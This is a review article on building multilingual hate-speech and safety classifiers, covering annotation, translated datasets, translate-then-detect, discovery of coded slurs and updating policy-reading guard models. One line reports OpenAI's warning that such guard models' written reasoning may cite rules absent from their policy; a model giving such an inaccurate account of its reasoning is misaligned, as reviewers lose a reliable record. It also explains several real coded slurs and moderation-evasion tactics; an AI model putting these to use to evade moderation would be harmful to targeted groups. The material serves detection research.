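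### Disagreement between annotators, and harm to them

Even well-chosen annotators disagree. One interviewee gave the example of *mathikkalla*, which means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Suppose seven of ten annotators come from a region where a word is harmless, and three from a region where it is an insult. A majority vote will label every post containing the word as harmless, including posts from the region where it is an insult. If the developer keeps all ten labels and records where each annotator comes from, the classifier can learn that the word's meaning is uncertain, and the platform can send such posts to a reviewer from the right region.

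Some disagreements also reflect who has more power. *Think Outside the Data* cites research on moderation during the Tigray war in Ethiopia, where moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how their teams labelled ethnic hate speech. Moderators from minorities had little say over policy.

Labelling can also harm the people who do it. Academics told the interviewers that they often gave undergraduates hate speech to label without being able to offer mental health support. The paper recommends telling annotators in advance what the work involves, letting them opt out, supporting their wellbeing and paying them properly. It mentions Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays nearly 20 times the local minimum wage.

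To save labelling time, some researchers first used software to find posts that were likely to be negative. This probably makes the work more distressing, because annotators see a higher share of abuse. It also carries the software's mistakes into the dataset. Google's Perspective API, for instance, did not account for the fact that calling someone "dawg" is friendly in America but disrespectful in Kenya.

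### PolyGuard's 1.91 million examples

Translating an existing English dataset avoids most of this work. *PolyGuard* assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, each with a user's prompt and, in many cases, an AI system's answer. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots. In November 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0* trained its multilingual guard on most of the 1,080,192 PolyGuard examples that include an answer.

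Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each labelled the English examples by category of harm, and a larger Llama model resolved differences between their labels with the help of WildGuardMix's existing labels. The developers then copied the labels to the translations. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on multilingual text.

People checked 50 examples in each of the 16 languages other than English and gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. The majority's verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the original and the translation, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) But the same people judged both versions, which probably made their verdicts more consistent. Agreement between different annotators was much lower. The paper reports 0.46, but its figures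 for individual languages average only 0.41. So translation seems to have preserved most labels, but people often disagreed about what the label should be.

The developers also trained one of their guards, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on each part of the data separately.

| Training data | F1 on translated WildGuardMix test | F1 on other multilingual tests | Recall on a third group of tests |
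|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

There were less than a third as many real conversations as translations, but they were about as useful on tests from other sources. The real conversations look much worse only on the first test, which comes from the same English dataset as the translated training examples. A developer who used only that test would greatly overrate the translations.

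Removing poor translations from the training data didn't reliably help. It lowered the Qwen-based guard's scores on most tests but raised those of a Mistral-based guard. Choosing the right translation system matters more in some languages. GPT-4o rated 98% of one system's Hindi translations of the test prompts as bad, compared with 4% for another, because the first system doesn't support Hindi. PolyGuard covers no low-resource languages, which its developers attribute to a lack of good enough multilingual models to extend their method.

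A label copied from an English sentence to its translation can also be wrong. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) reports that translation systems very often produced toxic wording for English terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". A harmless English sentence can therefore become an insult in translation but keep the label "safe". Newer systems may make this mistake less often.

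### Examples written or labelled by AI

A developer can ask a language model to write new examples in the target language instead of translating existing ones. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports that, in general text classification, an average of about 20 generated samples in low- and medium-resource languages was enough for small models to match or beat the large model that wrote them.

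*Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026) found that models learned less from generated text than from the same number of human-labelled examples. It studied a different task, identifying how sentences relate to each other in English and Urdu. Using the full set of generated examples raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The model that generated the best English examples wasn't necessarily the best for Urdu.

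For hate speech, *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) used several language models to label ordinary web text in four languages. Training on these labels improved F1 by 10.6% for a model with 1 billion parameters, but by only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. Perhaps the larger model had little left to learn from the labels. Few of the web texts were hateful, and this shortage was worst in low-resource languages.

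Model-generated hate speech also tends to be repetitive. *PersonaHate* (2026) attributes this to direct prompts and fixed templates, and instead has the model adopt many different personas. But whatever the persona, a model won't use a term it doesn't know. If it has never encountered *madoadoa* as an insult, it won't put it in a training example unless someone supplies the word and its meaning.

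### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with labelled examples in only 13. They started with XLM-R, a multilingual model that had learned from ordinary text in all 100, and chose the training languages in four steps:

1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into every language.
2. They averaged XLM-R's vectors for these prompts to get one vector per language.
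3. A clustering algorithm sorted the 100 vectors into eight groups of similar languages.
4. They picked one or two languages with more data from each group.

The 13 languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. Bansal and Mishra call them all high-resource, although the interviews about data scarcity included Tamil and Swahili. They machine-translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained two small classifiers, with 0.28 and 0.56 billion parameters.

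The classifiers did almost as well in 11 low-resource languages outside the training set as in English. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over six tests, for English and six of the 11 languages. It also gives the larger model's score on one of those tests, JBB-Behaviors.

| Language | Smaller model, average | Larger model, average | Larger model, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training set) | 83.7 | 86.3 | 78.1 |
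| Javanese | 85.7 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 82.2 | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Thai | 77.7 | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 79.1 | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 81.0 | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 78.5 | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The averages are less impressive than they look. Three of the six tests (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2k) contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. JBB-Behaviors is harder because half of its prompts are harmless. A classifier that flagged everything would score 67 on it, and the larger model scored only 68.6 in Thai. The non-English versions of all six tests are machine translations, like the training data.

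The results were mixed on data that reflects local norms. The larger model scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a dataset in Indian languages, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope. The smaller model scored 69.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, and DuoGuard, another small guard, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this weakness and regard their method as a best effort given how little native data exists.

Transfer between languages seems to work well on translated prompts. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored 86.1, slightly better than the 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi. Since the Sindhi training examples were translations, this doesn't show that Hindi data could replace posts by Sindhi speakers.

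The clusters may matter less than proposed. On six Indian languages, a classifier trained on Hindi beat one trained on Chinese by 3.6 points, 86.3 to 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained classifier led by only 0.8 points. Training on both languages gave the best result in each group, at over 87. Much of the benefit may therefore come from variety in the training languages. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would test this.

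### Translating each post before classifying it

A platform can also leave its English classifier as it is and translate every post into English. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, WMT 2025) compares this approach with classifying posts in the original language. It uses human-written, human-labelled posts in 17 languages and treats hate speech and other toxic language as one category. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one.

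Translation outperformed classifiers in 13 of 16 languages when the classifiers were "out-of-distribution", meaning that their training data came from a different source than the test posts. An example would be a classifier trained on French tweets and tested on French video comments. When classifiers were trained on the same kind of data as the test posts, translation outperformed them in only three of seven languages. So translation is a good first choice for a platform without suitable labelled data, but it doesn't make such data unnecessary.

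The 13 wins may slightly overstate translation's advantage. Bell and colleagues compared the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best classifier for the original language, and there were more combinations than original-language classifiers to choose from. When they used one multilingual classifier for both the originals and the translations, translation still did better in 12 of 16 cases.

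Translation helped more in languages with more text online and better translations. In the web collection used to measure the amount of online text, Amharic had about 280,000 documents and Russian had 605 million. Translation therefore tends to help less in the languages whose classifiers most need it, and it could widen the gap between languages.

Translation systems based on chatbots also sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts. The English classifier may then score the refusal instead of the post. Further training on translation examples made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often in every language. It also raised AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more data, but made detection worse in some low-resource languages.

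Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge directly whether posts were toxic. In six of seven low-resource languages, it was more accurate on English translations than on the originals. A small English classifier working on translations also outperformed Llama in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. A small classifier is still much cheaper to run on millions of posts.

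### How translation loses a coded meaning

A translation system has to choose one meaning for each word, usually the most common one, which for a coded term is the innocent meaning. The English classifier receives only the translation, so it cannot recover the coded meaning.

*Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) collects examples from posts about LGBTQ people that GPT-3.5 translated and then misclassified. A southern Italian slur for gay men became "rich man", and a vulgar northern Italian term became "big bus". In a post mixing Tamil and English, the number 9 meant that someone is transgender, but GPT-3.5 translated the comment as a compliment, "you are a 9 out of 10".

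An accurate translation can lose the meaning too. *Madoadoa* means "spots", but an English classifier would not normally treat "spots" as an ethnic insult. Codes based on sound, such as the Chinese pun on "ice deep underground", disappear because the English words don't sound alike.

If the classifier can't catch a post that has lost its hateful meaning, then:

recall of the whole system = share of hateful posts whose meaning survives × recall on those posts

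Suppose a system translates posts into English, and its classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts whose meaning survives translation and none of the rest. If the meaning survives in 95% of openly hateful posts and 30% of coded ones, the system catches 76% of the openly hateful posts and 24% of the coded ones. A better English classifier can raise the share of coded posts caught to 30% at most.

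Chan and colleagues' results fit this account. Translation lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.60 to 0.54 in Italian, from 0.75 to 0.68 in Chinese and from 0.36 to 0.32 in mixed Tamil and English. Further training raised all these scores, but models trained and tested on translations still did worse than those trained and tested on the originals. In Italian, the F1 was 0.74 with translations and 0.84 with the originals. One would expect this gap if translation had removed information needed to classify the text.

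Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, likewise found that translating captions made newer models worse at detecting hateful memes in six languages. They did not translate any text inside the images, so the mismatch between that text and the translated captions may explain some of the loss.

These results are consistent with the 13 wins, because Chan and colleagues gave the same model both versions of a post, while most of the wins came against classifiers that lacked suitable training data. Translation helps if the English classifier's advantage is greater than the loss from translating, which is more likely for open abuse than for coded terms.

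Translation can also reveal harm. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, had five language models label about 4,500 Urdu posts, translate them into English and label them again. Depending on the model, the label changed for 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 31.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) of posts. Each model labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts harmful in English but not in Urdu. The study doesn't establish which label was right, and its human labels are doubtful. In 1,216 cases, annotators had chosen "hate" but all five models labelled the original harmless, and the researchers didn't review these cases by hand. In a pilot, they had found a post labelled "hate" that defended a religious minority.

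The choice of translation system also mattered. On 125 of the posts, 12–15% of labels changed with Google Translate and 19–25% with NLLB, an open system. A platform could classify both the original and the translation and review a post if either scores high, but this would cause more false alarms.

Working through English can also make a model's explanations less specific. In one example from *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled a Chinese post as hate speech. Its Chinese explanation quoted the slur, but its English one mentioned only general hostility. A reviewer who read only the English version wouldn't learn which word to look for in future posts.

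### Extremist text that models have already read

Guard models and chatbots also learn from the web text that developers use for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimated how much of this text is extremist. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open English collection of about 3 trillion tokens, and had language models screen them using three definitions of extremism, including the UK government's. GPT-4o mini then rechecked the documents those models flagged.

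Mattheis, who studies extremism, then read 30 of the remaining texts. Ten contained extremist narratives (nine right-wing and one left-wing), and six contained hate speech without such narratives. The rest included news reports and four political discussions from outside Europe and North America that she couldn't classify without knowing the local context. None of the 30 texts was jihadist. The researchers suggest this may be because platforms remove jihadist material more strictly, but the sample is too small to be sure.

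Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that at least 1 document in 2,000 contains extremist content or hate speech, which would be 2.5 million in the whole collection of about 5 billion. They expect hundreds of thousands even if the estimate is ten times too high. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on the 30 texts, but it is also conservative because they couldn't count documents that the first models missed.

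It isn't obvious that developers should remove all of this material, because a model trained on extremist writing may repeat it but may also be better at recognising it. Nikolaev and Mattheis leave the question open, and they didn't test how the documents affect a model's behaviour. Their sample provides no information about other languages.

### Publishing extremist datasets

A public dataset of extremist posts helps researchers build and compare classifiers, but it also exposes more people to the posts. People who want to evade detection can study it to see what developers train on. *PolyGuard* acknowledges that its data might help someone create harmful content and mentions plans to restrict the data's use.

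Published material can also end up in other models' training data. Some of the extremist texts in Dolma came from an archive of leaked chats that investigators had put online to expose extremist groups. If a model's pretraining data includes a test set, the model's score on that test may be too high.

Some researchers publish only the posts' identification numbers, so others have to retrieve the text from the platform, which may have deleted many of the most hateful posts by then. *Think Outside the Data* suggests following medicine, where companies share anonymised clinical trial data with vetted researchers for approved studies. For extremist material, the vetting would have to be open to researchers in countries such as Kenya or Peru, who are often the ones with the local knowledge to label it.

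## Finding new coded terms early

Before developers can teach a classifier a new coded term, someone has to notice it. Software can help by searching large numbers of posts for words used in similar ways to known codes. People then read posts containing each word it finds and decide whether the word has a coded meaning. Adding the confirmed terms to a live classifier is a separate job.

### Word frequencies and word neighbours

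The simplest method is to look for words that are much more common on an extremist forum than in general text:

frequency ratio = (uses per million words on the forum) / (uses per million words in general text)

Suppose analysts have 2 million words from the invented forum where "pigeons" is a slur, and 100 million words of general text. "Pigeons" occurs 300 times in the forum text and 600 times in the general text, or 150 and 6 times per million words, so its ratio is 25. The word "thread" has a ratio of 40 because forum users talk about the forum. A newly coined word may not occur in the general text, so analysts usually add a small number to every count to avoid dividing by zero.

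Embeddings can help separate slurs from ordinary forum jargon. A model learns a vector for each word from the words around it, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Analysts compare two vectors with cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. If a known slur has the vector (3, 4) and "pigeons" has (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

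| Word | Forum uses per million words | General uses per million words | Frequency ratio | Similarity to known slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pigeons | 150 | 6 | 25 | 0.96 |
| thread | 800 | 20 | 40 | 0.00 |
| town | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.60 |

Only "pigeons" scores high on both measures. But the minority's neutral name would probably score high on both too, because forum users write about the same people with and without slurs. A person has to read the posts to tell a coded term from a neutral one.

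The vectors also have to be trained on the forum's own text, because in general text the vector for "pigeons" would be close to that of "seagulls". Analysts can train one set of vectors on the forum and another on general text, then look for words whose nearest neighbours differ. They can also compare sets from different years to find words whose meaning has changed.

In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues combined frequency and context to find antisemitic phrases. They started with 659 posts containing known antisemitic expressions, mostly from lightly moderated platforms. They selected two- and three-word phrases that were distinctive of particular posts and frequent overall, then removed known terms and phrases with explicit Jewish references. This left 94 candidates, of which 29 were antisemitic according to glossaries and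 manual checks. The software then compared the context of each candidate with the contexts of 14 known terms.

The best version found 24 of the 29 antisemitic phrases (83% recall) but wrongly selected 14 others, including "plain sight" and "big part" (63% precision). That is a useful improvement on reading all 94 candidates, but the test was fairly easy because 72% of the posts were antisemitic. The software also compares each candidate with the median candidate, so even in a batch of harmless phrases, half would score above the median and the software could select many of them.

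The same researchers report that knowing coded terms greatly improves a classifier. Their ordinary classifier had an F1 of 0.86. When they combined it with a second classifier based on coded terms, flagging a post if either classifier did, the F1 was 0.96. But the published figures are inconsistent. The coded-term classifier alone made about 34 false alarms, so the combined system should have made at least that many, yet its published precision implies only about eight.

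### An adaptive word list

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, used word neighbours to keep a list of slurs up to date. They merged six public lists and removed usually harmless words, such as "India", which would have led the software to suggest the names of other countries. This left 749 words. They searched for words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to a listed one and checked every result by hand, rejecting 36%. The largest updated list had 1,433 words.

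With this list, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 79% to 85%. The researchers also built a hybrid system, which gives a language model the text and a row of ones and zeros showing which listed words occur in it. According to the paper's abstract, this system is 95% accurate on most datasets, but in the detailed results it reaches that level on only two of six.

The more relevant comparison is between the original and updated lists. For the three language models that other researchers had already adapted to hate speech, the updated list gave higher accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons, the same in three and lower in four. So the new words probably help somewhat, but less consistently than the abstract suggests.

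It is harder to say whether the method finds new slurs early. Ali and colleagues attribute a fall in older classifiers' accuracy from 90% to 76% to changes in language, but a difference in labelling could easily explain it. They counted all abusive tweets as hate speech, while the original dataset kept offensive language separate. The 76% figure also comes from tweets posted in 2016 and 2017, around the time of the research that produced the classifiers, so language had little time to change.

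The hybrid system also flagged 663 of 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022, including 65 that a commercial service had missed. Most of those 65 contained newer words such as "karen" and "sigma". One was "typical sigma behavior", which does not seem to be hate speech. The commercial service flagged 80 tweets that the hybrid system missed.

The paper argues that the method could expose campaigns like "Operation Google", in which 4chan users in 2016 replaced slurs with the names of technology companies. It doesn't test this. On a general platform, ordinary mentions of Google would far outnumber the coded ones, so the method would probably need separate vectors for the communities involved.

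### Watching terms over time

A term's history can help reviewers decide which candidates to check first. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (De Kock, 2024) used conversations in misogynist communities to build vectors for both words and users, and let the vectors change over time. Each term in the resulting word list has an estimate of its relevance to a particular community at a particular time. A word that one community uses heavily this year can therefore rank high even if it is rare in the full archive.

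Some forum words, such as "gorillion", lay dormant for a long time and then suddenly became more common on mainstream platforms. Benzoni therefore recommends treating such a rise as an early warning. Analysts would keep a list of forum words and compare each word's current weekly count on larger platforms with its usual count. Since most new forum terms die out, they could save full investigations for those that begin to spread.

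However, the warning comes only after a term has started to spread, and it depends on access to data from several platforms. A news event can also make a harmless word surge. Benzoni doesn't report how many false alarms such a system would produce or how much warning it would give.

### FETCH: recovering known dog whistles

Language models can propose candidates directly. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, compared this approach with older ones on a standard test. Each system receives a collection of posts and about a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the rest. There are three collections:

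- 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle according to GPT-4
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right
- 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contain a listed term

The score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because a person has to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

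The first of the older methods collects the nearest neighbours of the known terms, then the neighbours of those words. The second hides a known term in a sentence and has a language model predict what could fill the gap.

The researchers' own system, EarShot, takes each post containing a known term and finds the post most similar to it. In one version, a language model lists any dog whistles in the similar posts. In the other, a classifier or language model keeps only the suspicious posts, and keyword software extracts their most distinctive words. The table gives each method's best F0.5 score out of 100.

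| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word neighbours | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Filling the gap | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EarShot, filter and keywords | 14.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| EarShot, language model lists terms | 23.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

EarShot's two versions performed very differently on Twitter, which their F0.5 scores don't show. The keyword version had a precision of 10% and a recall of 1.5%, so it found about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms in about 20 suggestions. The language model found 60% of the terms, or more than 80, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right. One person would need 150 hours to check its roughly 9,000 suggestions at a minute each. The keyword version scores higher because F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, but a team with enough analysts might reasonably prefer the language model's longer list.

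The keyword version's filtering can also discard the most valuable candidates. Its best filter on Gab was a hate speech classifier, which let through mostly posts with overt slurs. Word neighbours scored lower on Gab but found subtler terms. None of the systems found any emoji codes, and they had trouble with recent terms such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020.

FETCH measures how well a system recovers an existing list, which is only a partial test of discovery. The list includes very common expressions, such as "public school" and "middle class", and a tweet containing a listed expression counts as a dog whistle whatever its author meant. The language models may also have seen the list during training. On the other hand, a new dog whistle counts as a mistake because it isn't on the list.

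Sasse and colleagues therefore searched the suggestions by hand for new terms. On Reddit they found "zogbots", a term for people supposedly controlled by a Jewish government. On Gab they found "Wakanda", used to mock Black people. They also found "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" there, which most people use without any antisemitic meaning. They found nothing new on Twitter, the most realistic of the three collections.

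The language models in this test are old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Current models would probably do better, especially with better instructions. Firoozfar and colleagues found that describing the mechanisms of coded language in the prompt raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points over the best of four earlier descriptions for GPT-5.4, but by only 1.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those gains were in recognising coded posts, which is easier than finding unknown terms among millions of tweets.

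### HALTT: from 21,263 candidates to 19 words

HALTT, the list of words like "snowflake" that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, came from a longer process of elimination. Franzese and colleagues began with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists of offensive words:

1. They kept 6,696 words after removing plurals, very short words and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry.
2. They kept 2,503 that had both an offensive and a neutral definition, and that occurred at least four times in both old newspapers and modern posts.
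3. A small language model read the definitions without seeing the word itself and decided whether the word had both kinds of meaning. This left 522.
4. Two Gemini 3 models judged the words once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in that of a modern one. Words that only one of the two roles considered offensive were candidates, and 23 came up for both models.
5. The researchers read definitions and example texts and removed four, including "troll" and "yahoo".

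The language models' answers varied with the prompt and from run to run. In step 3, adding two worked examples and some quotations to the prompt increased the number of words left from 522 to 2,427. In step 4, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their candidates, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its candidates, and kept only those that appeared in both models' pools. Anyone who asks a chatbot for new coded terms only once should expect a rather arbitrary selection.

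HALTT can't discover a completely new term, because every candidate was already on a list of offensive words. An invented word such as "goyslop" would also fail the requirement to appear in newspapers from before 1965. HALTT has only 19 words, all in English, which is far too few for a filter, and blocking them would also remove posts about curry and snow. Franzese and colleagues instead propose using the list to test whether a classifier can tell a word's offensive sense from its ordinary one.

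### What false discoveries cost

Every method so far produces some candidates that people have to reject. In a study of the Incels and Stormfront forums, de Kock and colleagues used software to select 3,050 words from each forum. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these groups then read ten posts for each word. They accepted 1,401 words as insider terms for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

The researchers earned $37 an hour. If each word took two minutes, one forum would cost about $3,800, or roughly $3 per accepted term for Incels and $9 for Stormfront. A large platform could afford this. Finding people who know the groups well enough may be harder, and each forum's list here relied on one expert's judgement.

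Language models can shorten this work by explaining candidate terms, but their explanations need checking. Even with ten example posts, Llama 3.3 defined only 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly, perhaps because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols. It did better on Incels terms but misinterpreted "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. Incels use the phrase to mean committing a mass murder like Elliot Rodger's, so an analyst who trusted the model's explanation could overlook a threat.

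Searching for the word parts that incels reuse would find many new terms, since 570 of the accepted terms contain one of seven such parts. But a search for "-cel" would also find ordinary words like "cancel" and "excel".

A false candidate does more harm if it gets through. A platform that treated "oligarchy" as antisemitic would flag much ordinary political criticism. Even a correctly identified insider term may be harmless, since extremists also use their slang to discuss exercise or films. Sasse and colleagues warn that discovery tools could misclassify minority dialects as coded hate, or expose coded language that protects activists and marginalised groups. For example, such a tool could expose the Arab Facebook users who altered their spelling to avoid moderation.

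People also find terms that software misses. In *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (The Conversation), members of the team behind the antisemitic-phrase software say they started with 46 terms from a glossary. Trained researchers identified 24 more, including "DOTR", short for "Day of the Rope", a reference to a neo-Nazi novel. At that stage, the software considered only two- and three-word phrases, so it couldn't have suggested "DOTR".

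### Discovery outside English

Most of this work is in English. FETCH, HALTT and the adaptive word list are limited to English, and the posts from Incels and Stormfront are about 90% English. Sasse and colleagues cite three studies of Swedish dog whistles that used embeddings or changes in meaning. For *Online anti-Semitism across platforms* (De Smedt, 2021), annotators compiled more than 2,000 antisemitic expressions in English and German, and two people scored each for toxicity. This shows that people can collect such terms by hand in another well-resourced language, but the study didn't test automatic discovery.

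More recent work covers Chinese. Cui and colleagues collected only new toxic terms that a web search could already explain, so their study doesn't test early discovery. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested how well language models recognise coded language in Chinese reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest recall and Qwen2.5-7B the highest precision. The reviewers were mostly hiding complaints about food and service, so the results are only indirect evidence about hate speech.

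These methods are probably harder to use in a low-resource language. A frequency ratio needs a large collection of general text, and embeddings need many examples of each word. Inconsistent spelling divides those examples among several forms. Most of the methods also start from known slurs, which a speaker of the language has to supply. For Hausa or Amharic, asking local researchers and community groups which terms they have noticed may well work better at first than any of these methods.

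### Whether to publish the lists

Publishing a list of coded terms can show the people who use them which ones outsiders have recognised, so they can switch to others. It can also teach newcomers the vocabulary. The Israel Institute of New Zealand's *How antisemitic language is being rehabilitated online and why it matters* (2026) acknowledges that exposing dog whistles may amplify them, but argues that ignoring them lets them become normal, and favours naming them and explaining their history.

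Moderators can't act on a coded term they don't recognise, and teachers and parents can't challenge it. ADL publishes explanations of coded terms, including one that it says gained traction only in 2025. Franzese and colleagues argue that documenting evasion is crucial to better moderation. Published explanations may also help future classifiers, because developers train language models on web text.

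None of these sources measures whether publication makes extremists change their vocabulary faster, so neither side has strong evidence. The risk probably depends on what someone publishes. Extremists already know what their own terms mean, so they would learn little from a glossary except that outsiders know them too. A platform's list of the exact terms it blocks would be much more useful to them, because they could check a post against it before uploading.

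Researchers and platforms can also share knowledge without publishing everything. De Kock and colleagues give their data and models only to verified researchers who sign an agreement on responsible use. Benzoni would rather teach people how fringe terms become respectable than have them memorise individual words. That knowledge would still be useful after the current terms have gone out of fashion. Moderators also need the specific terms, and a platform can give them a new candidate term privately while analysts are still checking it.

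## Updating a detector that is already in use

Suppose analysts have confirmed that the invented slur "pigeons" has spread from its forum to a large platform whose classifier treats it as harmless. The platform's developers can respond in five main ways.

| Method | Speed | Main cost | Effect on other languages | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Minutes | Checking harmless matches | None without translated entries | Flags posts about birds |
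| Policy in the prompt | Minutes, plus testing | A slower, more expensive check | Depends on how well the model reads each language | Misapplies exceptions |
| Retrieved examples or definitions | Minutes to hours | Collecting examples, longer prompts | Depends on the search model | Finds nothing similar, or follows a wrong example |
| Fine-tuning on new examples | About a day | Training data and testing | Can raise or lower scores in any language | Learns the word without its context, or forgets old skills |
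| Full retraining | Days to weeks | Labelling, computing and testing | Can raise or lower scores in any language | Arrives after the term has gone out of fashion |

The speeds for retrieval and retraining come from *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), and the speed for fine-tuning comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most of the entries about other languages are engineering judgement, because both teams worked with English or Chinese data.

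### Word lists

Adding a word to a list takes little work, but acting on the matches may remove many harmless posts. If 1,000 posts a day contain "pigeons" and 50 of them use it as a slur, removing every match would delete 950 harmless posts. The entry would also miss "p1geons" and any translation of the slur.

Combining a list with a language model doesn't entirely solve this. Ali and colleagues report that their hybrid system missed an insult containing "xenophobes" and "halfwits", and they think this happened because neither word was on the list. A commercial classifier flagged the same post.

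A list is more useful for choosing which posts need a closer look than for choosing which to delete. If it flags a thousand posts a day, that is too many to delete, but a slower and more accurate model can check them all.

### Guard models that read their policy

A conventional classifier infers a platform's rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. With a guard model that takes its policy in the prompt, developers can edit the text instead. For the new slur, they could add:

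> "Pigeons" is a slur when it refers to people. Flag posts that use it this way. Do not flag posts about birds, or posts that quote the slur to report or criticise it.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the company's two open models of this kind for new or changing harms for which developers have few examples. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. The company says it can change the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

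The hardest test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives a model several policies at once and counts its answer as right only if it judges the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they came from. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. Training a model to read policies helped considerably, but both open models still made at least one mistake in most of their answers. On two public moderation datasets, the gain in F1 was only 2.5 to 4.2 points.

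OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform models that are given a policy to apply. It also warns that these models' written reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the reasoning as a reliable account of the policy. The approach is weaker in some languages, as Abdullahi and colleagues found when they translated conversations from English into African languages.

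Having a model read a policy for every post takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers in some areas to select which texts Safety Reasoner should examine.

This kind of screening can keep a policy update from working. A small classifier that has never learned the new slur will probably score "there are too many pigeons in this town" as harmless, so the policy-reading model will never receive it. In an invented example, the first model passes on 20% of the posts with the slur and the second recognises 90% of those, so the system catches only 18%. Using a word list to send every post containing "pigeons" to the second model would raise this to 90% of the posts that spell the word normally. Combining the word list with the two models is engineering judgement, but it would let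 the platform use the new rule before retraining the small classifier.

A compact model may be fast enough to check every post. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron 3.5 took about 33 milliseconds on average to check text against a custom policy without writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning took longer and didn't consistently improve F1.

### How well guards follow unfamiliar rules

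*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 40,000 policies for training small guard models and tests the models on rules that were not in the training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories. The DynaGuard model still scored 72.5 when it answered without reasoning first.

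Training on custom policies seems to matter more than general safety training. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.3 on the same test after training only on ordinary safety data, and 75.4 after training only on the custom policies. Many of the rules concern business matters, such as not offering discounts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about slurs.

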